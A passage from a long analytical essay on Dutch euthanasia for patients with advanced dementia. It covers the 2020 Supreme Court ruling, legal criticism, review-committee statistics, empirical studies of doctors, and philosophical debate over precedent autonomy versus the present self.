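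The rule is harder to apply when a patient is plainly in distress but keeps saying that she wants to live, and official and academic accounts of it differ on this case. In their letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers write that a doctor cannot act if the patient's behaviour shows that she no longer wants what her directive asks for, even if she lacks capacity. They explain that in such a case her situation is evidently not the one she described, or she is not suffering unbearably. Pijnakker thinks contraindications can be relevant to assessing the patient's suffering but much less to determining her will, because the directive has taken its place.

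The Dutch Supreme Court gives some support to the second view. Its example is behaviour or speech from which the doctor must infer that the patient's actual condition does not match the one described in the request. A protest therefore matters as evidence of the patient's condition, and a protest from someone in torment may be evidence only of that torment. But the Court's use of the word "automatically" leaves some room for an incapable patient's statement to count as a withdrawal. The ministers and the review committees dropped that qualification and wrote that such a statement cannot be a withdrawal.

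An objection can also be behaviour that the doctor has to manage during the procedure. A patient with advanced dementia may be startled by strangers or pull at a drip without this bearing on whether she should die. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie accept that a doctor may give medication beforehand if there are signs that an incapable patient may become restless, agitated or aggressive, because the procedure should be as comfortable for her as possible.

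A doctor could misuse this permission, because the same movement can be a disturbance or a contraindication, and a sedated patient shows much less of either. The doctor must therefore weigh the contraindications before giving the sedative. The Court's reasoning covers sedation to prevent distress, but sedation to avoid finding out whether the patient objects would defeat the fifth condition. In the 2016 case, the District Court accepted an expert's opinion that the woman's reactions were reflexes that did not reach her consciousness, which made her movement only a disturbance to manage.

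Criminal courts will rarely examine this last stage. After the ruling, the Public Prosecution Service announced through the ministers' letter that, barring exceptions, it would not prosecute doctors when the only dispute was whether they had carried out the euthanasia with due medical care.

### What the Court did not have to decide

In an appeal in the interest of the law, the Supreme Court works with the facts as the lower court found them. De Bontridder and Mijnssen (2020) note in their newspaper defence of the ruling, *Euthanasie is juist niet het doden van een weerloze patiënt*, that it was taken as established in the proceedings that Arends had acted with integrity and openness. The Court also accepted the District Court's findings that the woman did not understand euthanasia and that nobody could make sense of what she said.

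The Court therefore did not have to decide what a doctor should do when a patient understands euthanasia, remembers that she asked for it, and clearly refuses. The first condition seems to imply that her refusal withdraws the written request, because she can still form and express a will about ending her life, and the request cannot replace it. The Court also did not have to consider a patient who understands the question on some days and not on others, which must be common as dementia progresses.

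Vink, in *Dementia & Euthanasia*, finds it remarkable that the Court also passed over "in total silence" Arends's remark that she would have continued even if the woman had said "I do not want to die". The omission has an innocent explanation, since the woman said nothing of the kind that morning and a criminal court judges what a defendant did. Still, the acquittal does not support the attitude behind the remark. A doctor who has decided beforehand to disregard any "no" cannot also be watching for contraindications.

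The Supreme Court also left open whether a patient may instruct her doctor to ignore her later protests, as the two deletion clauses instruct the operator to do. In a Dutch directive, such an instruction could help meet the third condition by showing that the patient had foreseen a protest and did not want it taken as a change of mind. But it could not show that she was suffering when the time came. If her protest were evidence that she was not suffering, the doctor would have to stop, whatever the directive said.

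The ministers also cautioned that the ruling concerned one particular case of advanced dementia, and that prosecutors might bring new cases to court if new questions arose.

### Whether a patient who can speak falls under Article 2(2)

The most basic criticism of the ruling concerns the wording of Article 2(2), which applies to a patient who is "no longer capable of expressing" her will. Buijsen points out that the article mentions both the ability to express one's will and the ability to make a reasonable appraisal of one's interests. The patient must have been able to appraise her interests when she wrote the directive, and must have lost the ability to express her will when the doctor acts on it. He argues that, read literally, this covers only someone in a deep coma.

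Vink, who counsels people about ending their lives, reaches a similar conclusion from the patient's side. He writes that people with advanced dementia express their will all the time, even if others can hardly understand it and it differs from the will they once had. The Act does not require them to be competent or their wishes to reach any particular cognitive level, so Article 2(2) does not apply to them if they can express a will. Vink thinks people who dread advanced dementia should act earlier, for example by asking for euthanasia while they are still capable.

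This reading is attractive in practice because no doctor would have to decide whether a spoken "no" counts. A patient able to say it could not be given euthanasia on the basis of a written directive. The reading would also rule out any comparison with a deletion clause for an emulation that can talk.

The Court avoided the literal reading by interpreting the lost ability as the ability to form and express a will about euthanasia in particular. A woman may be able to ask for another biscuit but have no view about euthanasia to express. The wording of Article 2(2) gives this interpretation some support. It contrasts the patient's present state with an earlier time when she could reasonably appraise her interests, which suggests that she no longer can. The literal reading would also make directives nearly useless to people with dementia, and Vink concedes that the debates in both houses of parliament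 support the usual interpretation.

Buijsen gives that concession less weight because he objects to the Court's reliance on those debates. He writes that the Court based its criminal judgment entirely on legislative history and cited only a few parliamentary documents from about twenty years earlier. A published statute is a public text, and the legislators' intentions do not settle what it means. He thinks the Court should have looked for the interpretation that best fits Dutch euthanasia law as a whole.

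According to Pijnakker, the Court defended its decision by arguing that the legislature sets the limits of lawful euthanasia. While the Act was before parliament, the government said it regarded a written directive as expressing the patient's present will, provided its content really fitted her situation. The government accepted that nobody could be certain she would still want the same thing. The person signing had to take that risk into account, and her doctor could point it out to her. If judges had excluded dementia afterwards, they would have taken away something parliament had deliberately provided.

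This answers well whether Article 2(2) covers dementia at all. It is weaker on how much weight an incapable patient's protest should have, because the parliamentary papers support both sides. Pijnakker quotes passages in which ministers gave priority to the later wish of a patient with dementia who could still make her will known. The ministers expected the directive to guide doctors mainly when a patient could no longer do so coherently.

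The prosecution based its case on those passages. It accepted that the woman's directive was clear, but argued that what a patient expresses after losing capacity is decisive. On this view, a patient needs capacity to request death but not to express a wish to live, and if she expresses both, the wish to live weighs more. The prosecutor accepted that a patient might therefore unknowingly prolong her own unbearable suffering.

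The District Court answered by defining "coherently" as clearly and connectedly, and therefore meaningfully. Under this definition, a patient who can still say the words but no longer understands what they mean has not coherently expressed a will. The Supreme Court found no error in the District Court's judgment. Much of the ruling on protests thus depends on the meaning of one adverb in an old parliamentary document. The prosecution's asymmetry is attractive because a doctor can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken death. But the woman had signed her directive to avoid the suffering that a delay would prolong, and by then she could no longer renew her request.

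### The European Convention

Buijsen's other main complaint is that neither judgment mentions fundamental rights, although Silvis had referred to them repeatedly. Dutch courts may not test statutes against the constitution, but they must disapply a statute that conflicts with binding treaty provisions, such as Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private life.

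In *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 of the Convention includes a person's right to decide how and when her life will end, if she can reach that decision freely and act on it. Article 2 of the Convention requires the authorities to stop a person from taking her life if she has not decided freely and with full understanding. Buijsen derives two limits from this case law. A state must not make the choice so easy that it endangers vulnerable people, or restrict it so much that the right has no practical value. The Supreme Court should have explained where Article 2(2) of the Dutch euthanasia act falls between these limits.

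The judgments contain no direct reply, but Silvis's appeals suggest one. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's account, he said the Act rests on protection of life, personal autonomy, compassion for suffering and human dignity. In his view, autonomy includes a competent person's right to make a written request for a time when she can no longer assess her interests. The woman decided freely and with understanding when she signed, and the requirement of present suffering, the independent doctors and the later review protect her afterwards.

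Buijsen acknowledges that the Strasbourg court leaves states a wide margin in this area and that lawyers generally consider the Act compatible with the Convention. It is unclear, however, when the person must fully understand the decision. *Haas* concerned a man who wanted to end his life at the time he was asking, so his decision and his death would have been close together, whereas a directive can separate them by years. If full understanding is needed only at signing, the Dutch rule looks compatible with the Convention, but if it is needed when the doctor acts, no directive for advanced dementia could meet the requirement. Buijsen allows that the Supreme Court may have found the best interpretation of the Act, but objects that it did not show this convincingly.

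### The ruling against the disciplinary board

In the disciplinary case, the Supreme Court held that the Central Board had relied too heavily on the review committee. A disciplinary court must decide for itself whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent professional should. Buijsen thinks this misunderstands disciplinary law. Doctors sit on both the committees and the boards, and the profession helped to write the committees' code. He argues that the boards had freely adopted that code as the professional standard, and that a court made up entirely of lawyers then told them they had chosen the wrong standard.

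He also doubts that good practice should require no more than the criminal law does, and asks whether a reasonably skilled doctor ought to end a patient's life without trying to tell her. Pijnakker reads the judgments more favourably, as returning the decision to the relationship between doctor and patient, in which the doctor can judge whether a conversation still means anything. The Court left disciplinary boards free to judge doctors by professional standards, but it removed the legal duty to attempt a conversation that the doctor has good reason to think impossible.

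## What Dutch doctors do when the patient says no

Doctors have rarely used the permission that the Supreme Court confirmed. The review committees (RTE) received 499 reports of euthanasia for dementia in 2025, according to their *Jaarverslag 2025*. In 492 of those cases the patient still had the capacity to ask for euthanasia, and in the other seven the doctor relied on a written directive.

The table compares this with earlier years. The 2019 figures come from DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020), the 2022 figures from van den Ende and Asscher's *No (true) right to die* (2024), and the 2024 figures from questions that members of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal) put to the government.

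| Year | Euthanasia for dementia | Patients with advanced dementia who could no longer ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 162 | 2 |
| 2022 | 288 | 6 |
| 2024 | 427 | 6 (provisional) |
| 2025 | 499 | 7 |

The 2024 figure is probably too low, because in 2025 the committees judged four more such cases that doctors had reported in 2024. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly number since 2015 at between two and eleven. Euthanasia for dementia has tripled since 2019, but almost all the growth is among patients who could still ask for it themselves.

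These figures cover only completed euthanasia. The RTE have no figures on refusals, but acknowledge that doctors may turn down more requests than they grant. If an incapable patient protests and her doctor gives up the plan, she does not appear in the figures.

The committees discuss each of the few completed cases of advanced dementia at a meeting, whereas they handle most other reports online. If the doctor relied on a directive, the committee also shows its draft judgment to members in all five regions before it decides. The RTE publish all of these judgments, including the eleven from 2025. They found against seven doctors that year, five for the way they carried out the euthanasia, one over the independent consultation and one for too little caution with a psychiatric patient. None of these findings were based on a doctor overriding a dementia patient's objection.

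### The code and the professional guidelines

In November 2020 the committees changed four points in their code to match the ruling, including those on discussing the death with the patient and sedating her beforehand. DutchNews.nl reported that they also allowed doctors to interpret a written request and accepted that doctors are best placed to judge whether a patient with dementia is suffering unbearably.

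Jacob Kohnstamm, who chaired the committees, said doctors could now worry less about "putting a noose around their own necks". Bert Keizer, who had criticised how Arends acted in the 2016 case, called the changes a good translation of that case into practice. But he opposed them and said very few doctors wanted to do this. About 220 doctors had earlier taken out an advertisement saying they would not secretly sedate a patient in this way.

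Accounts differ on when the Royal Dutch Medical Association dropped its stricter 2012 rule that the patient must confirm her directive. Coers, Scholten and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative focus group study on legal experts’ views regarding euthanasia requests*, attribute the change to the Supreme Court's ruling. Schuurmans, Crol and colleagues (2021), in *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, date it to 2015. Both may be partly right if the December 2015 guide described what the law allowed while the association still expected more of its members.

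The Dutch guideline on carrying out euthanasia allows a sedative beforehand, as Schuurmans and colleagues note, but the profession's guidance gives doctors little practical help with using one. One doctor told Coers and colleagues in 2020 that neither a pharmacist nor several other doctors could say how much midazolam to give by mouth, so the team had to improvise. In 2026 researchers were still calling for national guidance on when to sedate such a patient and with what dose.

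More recent rules deal with patients who are not properly unconscious. Since July 2025 the RTE have found against any doctor who lets 30 minutes or more pass between the coma-inducing drug and the last dose of muscle relaxant, unless the doctor has in the meantime given another dose of the first drug through a new, working drip. The medical and pharmacists' associations now tell doctors to start again if the patient is not deeply unconscious ten minutes after a full dose. The aim is to keep her from waking up paralysed and feeling that she is suffocating. Under these rules, doctors treat wakefulness as a sign that the needle has slipped out of the vein, which is a different problem from deciding whether a movement is a refusal.

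According to Coers and colleagues, another Dutch guideline, on decision-making capacity in long-term care, gives a wish to live priority over a euthanasia directive even if the patient expresses that wish poorly. Under the Supreme Court's rule, however, an incapable patient's "no" does not automatically withdraw her request. A doctor can comply with both by declining to perform euthanasia, since no patient has a right to it. A doctor who goes ahead despite a "no" can rely on the Court's ruling but acts against the care guideline.

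### Fourteen real cases

An interview study published by Coers and colleagues in June 2026 shows how doctors deal with these conflicts. It covers fourteen cases in which doctors considered euthanasia for a patient with dementia who had an advance directive, seven of which ended in euthanasia. The researchers held 29 interviews, with the fourteen doctors who had presented the cases, seven other doctors, three other care professionals and five relatives.

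The researchers found the doctors through a questionnaire in April and May 2019 and interviewed people between February and July 2020. The Supreme Court ruled midway through the interviews, so most, and perhaps all, of the cases predate the ruling. The study is therefore better evidence of how doctors behaved when the law was uncertain than of what they have done since.

Even among the seven patients who died, few depended entirely on their directives. Three still had decision-making capacity, two had doubtful capacity and two had lost it. In two of the fourteen cases, the patient appeared to have signed the directive after losing capacity.

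Coers and colleagues identified five considerations that guided the decisions:

1. how much weight to give the directive;
2. what the patient wanted now;
3. whether the suffering was unbearable;
4. whether there were reasonable alternatives;
5. how to carry out the plan.

Doctors trusted a directive more if the patient had written it in her own words and talked about it consistently for years. One doctor treated a clear refusal to live in a nursing home as a voluntary and well-considered request. Another thought a directive could only confirm that a wish had lasted. A general practitioner said that patients with dementia become "different people with different ideas", so a doctor must check whether the earlier opinion still applies.

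Checking was difficult because the patients' present wishes were often unstable. One woman sometimes asked for "that injection", but when a doctor explained that she would die immediately, she could not keep the idea in mind. A man who could no longer reflect on the decision wrote "dead" and "gone" on scraps of paper all day. If a patient's "no" does not count as a decision because she cannot understand it, neither does her request for an injection. Doctors still found it reassuring to hear the patient say yes. One from the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, which takes requests that other doctors find too difficult, imagined a patient who said "not after all" once but told the nurses twenty times a day that he wanted to die. The doctor would still need to hear the wish again from the patient himself.

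The same doctor's remarks on suffering show how an apparent refusal can become an argument for euthanasia. The doctor said that a patient sitting contentedly on the couch would not qualify, whatever the directive said, but that one who shouted "no, no, no", kicked, hit and cried might be showing signs of unbearable suffering. That could be correct if the patient behaved this way whenever carers washed him or left him alone. If he did it when a doctor came to discuss his death, he might be refusing euthanasia. A report that lists only the shouting and kicking would not show which it was.

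Relatives and doctors could also see a patient's life differently. A woman recalled that a doctor had turned down her husband's request, saying, "But he still dances." She described repeated falls, a catheter and nights of anguished shouting. In another case, a nurse thought that the unbearable suffering had shifted from a young man to his family. One doctor admitted having been "sucked into the spouse's perspective." After talking to a colleague, the doctor regained some distance and decided not to go ahead.

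Before agreeing to euthanasia, doctors considered a nursing home, medication for aggression or agitation, and palliative care. One had seen people who dreaded a nursing home flourish there after a few months. Another remembered a very restless and aggressive man. A short course of medication calmed him, and as his dementia progressed he seemed to enjoy life again. Some doctors who concluded that a case did not meet the due care criteria offered to stop life-prolonging treatment and, if the patient did not have long to live, to sedate him deeply until he died.

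In the interviews, doctors gave two answers about what to do if the patient resisted on the day. One had agreed with the family beforehand to stop immediately and said, "we are not going to hold someone down". A case manager in the same case slept for perhaps an hour the night before, wondering what would happen if the patient said no. The doctor who had mentioned the contented patient on the couch thought it more responsible to mix a sedative into a patient's coffee than to restrain him and inject it, provided the case met the legal requirements.

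Coers and colleagues report that many participants saw a sedative as a way to keep the procedure calm and avoid coercion, though one doctor who accepted the practice disliked it and spoke of having to "swallow hard". The promise to stop and the preference for coffee containing a sedative each come from one quoted doctor, and the researchers do not count how many others agreed. A team could promise to stop at any resistance and still sedate the patient first, but a sedated patient would seldom resist, so the team would seldom have to stop.

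The interviewees were probably more open to these requests than most Dutch doctors. Several worked for the Expertise Centre or had experience as independent euthanasia consultants. The doctors who presented the cases also suggested which colleagues and relatives to interview, and everyone described past events from memory.

### What specialists think a doctor should do

*Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025) reports how 30 medical, ethical and legal specialists answered questions about patients' objections. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's arguments and may then change their answers. The three rounds took place between May and July 2023. A statement reached consensus if at least 80% of the panel agreed or disagreed with it for similar reasons. The table gives the percentages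 who agreed with the three statements most relevant to a patient's objection.

| Statement | Medical | Ethical | Legal | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors should never ignore an incapable patient's present words and behaviour | 100 | 89 | 71 | 87 |
| A present wish to live, however inarticulate, must take precedence over the directive | 100 | 89 | 57 | 82 |
| Doctor and patient must still be able to communicate, at least non-verbally | 89 | 63 | 25 | 59 |

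The first two statements reached consensus, but the third did not. The second goes further than the Supreme Court's rule, under which the doctor considers what an incapable patient's protest shows about her condition. The legal panellists were much less sure of the second statement than the other panellists were, though only seven legal panellists answered, so 57% is four people.

Supporters argued that a doctor who recognises a wish to live cannot be convinced that the patient wants euthanasia or is suffering unbearably. They also thought the present person deserved protection from a former self who might not have foreseen what life with dementia is like. Opponents replied that the rule would make a directive an "empty shell". One lawyer thought it unbalanced to take signs of wanting to live more seriously than signs of wanting to die. Some panellists added that people who write directives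 do not always want a later wish to live to prevail. A person who signs a deletion clause with the words "whatever it then says" has explicitly asked that the emulation's later wish not prevail.

De Boer and colleagues defend the asymmetry by appealing to how doctors assess capacity. The more serious a decision's consequences, the more understanding a doctor requires, so a patient may have too little capacity to ask for death but enough to express a wish to live. The prosecutors had argued for a similar asymmetry in the 2016 case, but the courts did not accept it.

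The panel also rejected the kind of wording that had helped to clear Arends. De Boer and colleagues asked about directives that request euthanasia on admission to a nursing home, and 92% called them infeasible, mainly because moving into a nursing home does not prove that someone is suffering unbearably.

Lawyers disagreed just as much when they could discuss the question together. Coers and colleagues invited 21 legal experts to focus groups, and nine took part in two online sessions. The researchers excluded experts who had already published well-known views. A specialist in family law called the wish to live almost an animal instinct. She thought a patient who says "I don't want to die, or not now" could count as competent to express that wish, and she cited the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which favours helping people to decide over deciding for them. A health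 lawyer doubted whether a person with advancing dementia still has a will that others can discover. Another participant thought a doctor who follows Dutch law does not violate human rights.

Coers and colleagues write in their discussion that the participants agreed that present wishes should always take precedence, but their own results show that the participants were split. One of the researchers, Buijsen, had criticised the Supreme Court for ignoring human rights. The participants did largely agree that interpreting the patient was the doctor's job, and one called the doctor "the master of interpretation". This is little help to a doctor who wants to know what the law requires when a patient says no.

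### General practitioners and the advice to ask early

General practitioners carry out most euthanasia in the Netherlands. From January to March 2019, Schuurmans and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 894 of them, and 47.3% completed it. The questionnaire described a fictional 70-year-old, Mr Smit, who no longer recognised his wife and children. His doctor gave him an oral sedative, in case he became agitated or walked away, and then ended his life, relying on a directive Mr Smit had written ten months earlier.

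Of the doctors who answered, 178 thought Mr Smit's doctor had acted correctly and 210 did not. Of all respondents, 18% agreed that a directive can replace an oral request once communication is impossible, 42.2% disagreed, and 37.4% answered "maybe". Sedating such a patient before euthanasia was acceptable to 42.9% and unacceptable to 29.9%. Another 21.1% would accept it only under certain conditions, for example if the patient was restless and the directive mentioned sedation.

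Mr Smit never objected to euthanasia, so the survey shows only how uneasy doctors were when a patient could not confirm his request. They might well have been more reluctant if he had protested. They also answered after the review committee and a disciplinary board had found against Arends in the 2016 case, but before any criminal court had judged it, so some may since have become more willing to act.

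There are obstacles besides fear of prosecution. Van den Ende and Asscher write that many doctors have moral objections to ending the life of someone who cannot consent at that moment, and find it hard to establish unbearable suffering without talking to the patient. They describe the chance of receiving euthanasia on the basis of a directive as "close to zero" and the legal provision as a mostly theoretical option. The provision may even mislead people with early dementia into waiting until it is too late. They therefore recommend telling patients who want euthanasia for dementia to ask while they still have capacity, if they are already suffering unbearably.

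The Dutch right-to-die society calls this asking at "five to twelve". One of its spokespeople told NL Times that asking then takes courage, because a person gives up good days and weeks to avoid the situation she fears. If she waits, she may lose the ability to ask and yet not suffer in the way she expected. Marcel Gigengack, a specialist in geriatric care who advises on euthanasia, said that someone who calmly watches television all day cannot have euthanasia, despite her directive.

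## The contented patient: whether the earlier or the present self decides

A person may sign a euthanasia directive because she dreads spending the end of her life contentedly watching television, but Dutch law would not let a doctor act on it while she is content. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor who does not follow such a directive wrongs her.

Their standard example comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo had severe dementia, but a medical student who knew her recalled that she was "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". Dworkin supposed that Margo, while still capable, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In the example, she then catches pneumonia, which is easy to treat but will kill her if left untreated. Wijsbek and Nys, who defend the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling,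 instead give her a Dutch type of directive, which asks for euthanasia once she no longer recognises her closest family and has to live in an institution. They read Dworkin as strongly suggesting that her doctor should honour that request too.

### Two kinds of interest

Dworkin thinks that following Margo's earlier decision respects her autonomy and is also better for her. The second claim depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest.

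An experiential interest is an interest in how life feels. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual game of golf. People who do not enjoy golf are making no mistake, and their lives are no worse without it. A critical interest is an interest in living by one's values, for instance by being a loyal friend or finishing an important piece of work. Pursuing it may be unpleasant, and others can damage it without the person noticing. A man whose friends secretly despise him may enjoy every evening with them, but he lacks the friendship he cares about.

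Dworkin's argument about Margo's good then goes like this:

1. While capable, Margo had a critical interest in not living on with severe dementia.
2. She still has that interest, even though she can no longer think about it.
3. She cannot replace it with a new one. In a phrase that Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, quotes from the book, she has no sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future" that she could evaluate.
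4. Her enjoyment of her days is only an experiential interest, and critical interests take precedence when the two conflict.
5. It is therefore better for Margo, by the standards she set for her own life, that others follow her directive.

The fourth step rules out any trade-off, so no number of happy days could outweigh Margo's critical interest. Wijsbek and Nys call this ordering lexical, as in alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020), the philosopher Em Walsh suspects that convenient examples make this ranking appealing. Meaningful relationships obviously matter more than eating chocolate cake, but it is much less obvious that they matter more than acute pain. Hughes adds that critics find the distinction less clear than Dworkin supposes,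 and less important to many people's idea of a good life.

### Precedent autonomy

Dworkin made the argument from autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), seven years before he wrote about Margo. He asks why anyone should respect a choice that harms the person who makes it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, directives would deserve little respect, because nobody is the best judge of her interests in circumstances she has never experienced.

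Dworkin rejects this answer because we also respect choices that people know to be bad for them. Smokers may smoke even if they wish they didn't, and a patient may give up treatment so that someone who needs it more can have it. He concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. A person who cares about the shape of her whole life will also care about how it ends. This gives her precedent autonomy, or authority over what happens to her after she loses the capacity to decide. Dworkin assumes that the patient is still the person who signed, and accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not.

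Dworkin thinks Margo's present wishes have no comparable authority because she can no longer organise her life around any coherent set of values. Dutch doctors apply a different test, asking whether the patient can still form and express a will about euthanasia in particular. Dworkin asks about her general ability to direct her life, which a mildly demented person still has if her choices are fairly stable and in character. Such a person might be unable to follow a discussion of euthanasia. Her directive could then replace her request under the Dutch rule, while Dworkin would still let her decide. However, Dworkin would enforce the directive of a happy woman, whom Dutch law protects.

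Dworkin also addresses the patient who understands on some days and not on others, a case the Supreme Court did not have to decide. He thinks it would be a mistake to say that she regains autonomy on her good days, because giving structure to a life takes time. But he allows precedent autonomy only to someone who earlier made a decision about the circumstances she is now in. A family's belief that their energetic mother would have hated to live like this is not enough.

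### The patient as she is now

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, objects that Dworkin gives too little weight to the woman the decision affects. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argues for limiting such directives because people make advance decisions badly and because society has moral and legal duties to protect the interests of people with disabilities, including dementia. She had earlier used the term "self-paternalism" for the control that directives give a person over her later self. Dworkin calls this control autonomy because he regards both stages as parts of one person's life.

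Dresser's conclusion is modest, since "sometimes" leaves many directives in force. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a more radical view, that an incapable patient's interests depend entirely on her present physical and mental capacities. On this view, it is nonsense to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severely damaged minds. Dworkin's second step would then fail, because Margo would have lost her critical interest when she lost the ability to understand it.

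The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives a reason to focus on the present patient. Whoever decides for Margo can change only her present and future, and so should ask what would be best for her from now on. This is persuasive when the choice is between two ways of keeping her comfortable, but less so as a general rule. If carers filmed Margo in the bath to amuse their friends, most people would think they had wronged her, even if she never found out and would not have minded. That judgement is hard to explain if only her present capacities determine her interests.

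### Patients who still value things

Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* she disputes his claims that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy.

Jaworska separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world, which Dworkin treats as one ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that helping others is good or care deeply about her family, but she cannot work out how to act on these values because her short-term memory is failing. Dworkin would say she has lost her autonomy. Jaworska thinks the patient's remaining values are what matters, and that the person who decides for her should help her act on them.

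Suppose that such a woman once valued independence above everything and refused in writing to have her life prolonged with dementia. She no longer cares about independence, but she still values her relationships with her children. Jaworska argues that what the woman values now gives her a reason to live that can override the directive. Hawkins describes a patient who has lost the sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things, and not merely because they feel pleasant. If there are such patients, Dworkin's third step does not follow, because someone can be unable to survey her life and still have more than experiential interests.

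Jaworska's argument protects Margo only if Margo still values things, and her cheerfulness does not show that she does. She may simply enjoy whatever is in front of her. The woman in The Hague arguably fits the argument better. Her searches for her husband and her efforts to manage her "pupils" suggest that she still cared about her marriage and her work, but these were also a source of her distress.

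### A change that nobody can foresee

Walsh describes a real patient whom she calls Mrs Black. Mrs Black was diagnosed with mid-stage dementia at 85 and could not remember her relatives' names and faces. Her nurses found her exceptionally happy, and Walsh writes that she took great pleasure in her daily activities in the care home. She then developed a serious bacterial infection. Before her dementia, she had not wanted life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise family and friends. Walsh thinks defenders of directives would let her die, and that clinicians are right to be reluctant to do so.

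Walsh relies on the idea of a transformative experience. In *Whose Preferences?*, L. A. Paul explains that such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have imagined beforehand, and changes some of the things they care about most. Having a first child is one of Paul's examples. Walsh argues that dementia is also transformative, so the preferences that result from it are legitimate and deserve weight in medical decisions.

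Paul finds this plausible but is more cautious about what follows. Mrs Black prefers to go without treatment before the change and to have it afterwards, and she has no constant higher preference that could settle the matter. Paul concludes that there is no neutral fact about what Mrs Black "really" wants, and leaves open whose preferences should count. She does say that families should not treat the document as a record of what their relative wants now, or blame themselves if they cannot reconcile her earlier and present wishes.

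This weakens the directive's authority without giving that authority to the later patient. If neither stage of Mrs Black's life has a privileged view, her present contentment needs some further argument to override the directive. Walsh's claim that the new preferences are legitimate is meant to be that argument, but it depends largely on whether someone with severe dementia forms preferences about continuing to live or only enjoys being alive.

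Wijsbek and Nys reply that people facing dementia are not as ignorant as Walsh suggests. They can talk to relatives in the earlier stages, observe those in the later stages, and read novels about the illness. Some patients are happy, but many are not, and a person may reasonably plan for what is more likely. In the 2016 case, the woman's fears about life in a nursing home proved largely correct. Paul would answer that a person cannot learn from other people's dementia what her own will be like. Wijsbek and Nys grant this, but think a person still has enough information to decide.

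### Values revoked and values lost

The other reply to Walsh is that a person may object to living with dementia even if she knows that she will enjoy it. *The Authority of Advance Directives*, by the Dutch philosopher den Hartogh (2013), discusses a directive that he has carried in his wallet since the early 1980s. It refuses life-sustaining treatment in advanced dementia and, if that does not bring a quick and humane death, asks a doctor to end his life. His main reason is that he does not want advanced dementia to be part of his biography, or his grandchildren to remember him in that state, rather than fear of suffering. The thought that he might be happy watching *Teletubbies*, a television programme for toddlers, makes the prospect worse for him.

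Den Hartogh argues that dementia differs from a conversion because a patient who forgets what she once cared about has lost her values without rejecting them. Those values therefore still apply to her life, even though she can no longer apply them herself. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to hold people to values they have changed, and gives the example of Saul in the Bible, who persecuted Christians until he converted and became the apostle Paul. Paul revoked his earlier values, so nobody should use them to judge what is good for him.

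Wijsbek and Nys use this distinction to separate dementia from disabilities to which people adapt. A man who dreads needing a wheelchair may find that his life is good once he has one, and he may change his mind about what he can bear. Someone with severe dementia lacks the abilities needed to reconsider in this way. Dutch law similarly distinguishes withdrawing a request from no longer understanding it.

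The line is clear for Saul and for a patient who no longer knows what a nursing home is. It is much harder to draw for a woman in the first years of dementia who gradually stops minding that she forgets things. She may have found the illness more bearable than she expected and revised her values, or the illness may already have weakened her understanding of what she feared. Her family would probably see the same cheerfulness in both cases.

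Showing that Margo's old wish still applies does not show that it should prevail, because it might have to be weighed against her interest in staying alive. Den Hartogh tries to resolve this by arguing that in the last stage of dementia she has no such interest.

Den Hartogh begins with Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once it comes. The usual reply is that death deprives us of good experiences. Den Hartogh finds this unsatisfying because nobody remains to be worse off without them. In his view, death harms people by interrupting plans and relationships that give meaning to what went before. His example is a woman who struggles through illness and poverty to finish medical school and dies in a traffic accident the day before she is due to receive her degree. On this account, a patient who cannot connect today with yesterday or tomorrow has no such plans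 for death to interrupt. If she goes on living, it is better that her days are pleasant, but their pleasantness is no reason for her to live longer.

This argument may prove too much. A dog has no career for death to interrupt, yet most people think that someone who painlessly kills a healthy, happy dog deprives it of something. Den Hartogh acknowledges that this deprivation view is standard and that the philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts it. McMahan therefore grants that a patient with Alzheimer's has an experiential interest in survival, but he thinks the character of her life as a whole should take priority. If he is right about that interest, Margo's case involves a real conflict, and the fact that she never revoked her directive does not settle it.

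Den Hartogh makes a different argument about earlier stages of dementia. He agrees with Jaworska that patients keep critical interests for longer than Dworkin may have assumed. But he argues that a patient who is still aware of herself is also aware that she is deteriorating, and that this normally causes severe suffering. She can escape it only by denying reality or by reaching a stage in which she no longer reflects on anything. This may be true of many patients, but it is an empirical generalisation, and it does not fit the patients whom one Dutch doctor had seen flourish in nursing homes.

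### Killing and withholding treatment

Wijsbek and Nys criticize Dworkin for not distinguishing between letting Margo die of pneumonia and giving her a lethal injection. They argue that it always violates a patient's autonomy to treat her against her will, so her doctor must honor a valid refusal of antibiotics even if she is now happy. Declining to kill her does not violate her autonomy, because patients have no right to be killed. Such a right would give doctors a duty to kill, which no country has ever imposed.

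Margo's doctor must therefore leave her pneumonia untreated if her document refuses treatment, but he may decline if it requests euthanasia. Wijsbek and Nys do not think her happiness alone gives her a reason to go on living, but they recognise that people disagree strongly about this and that a doctor whose contented patient has a euthanasia directive faces a painful dilemma.

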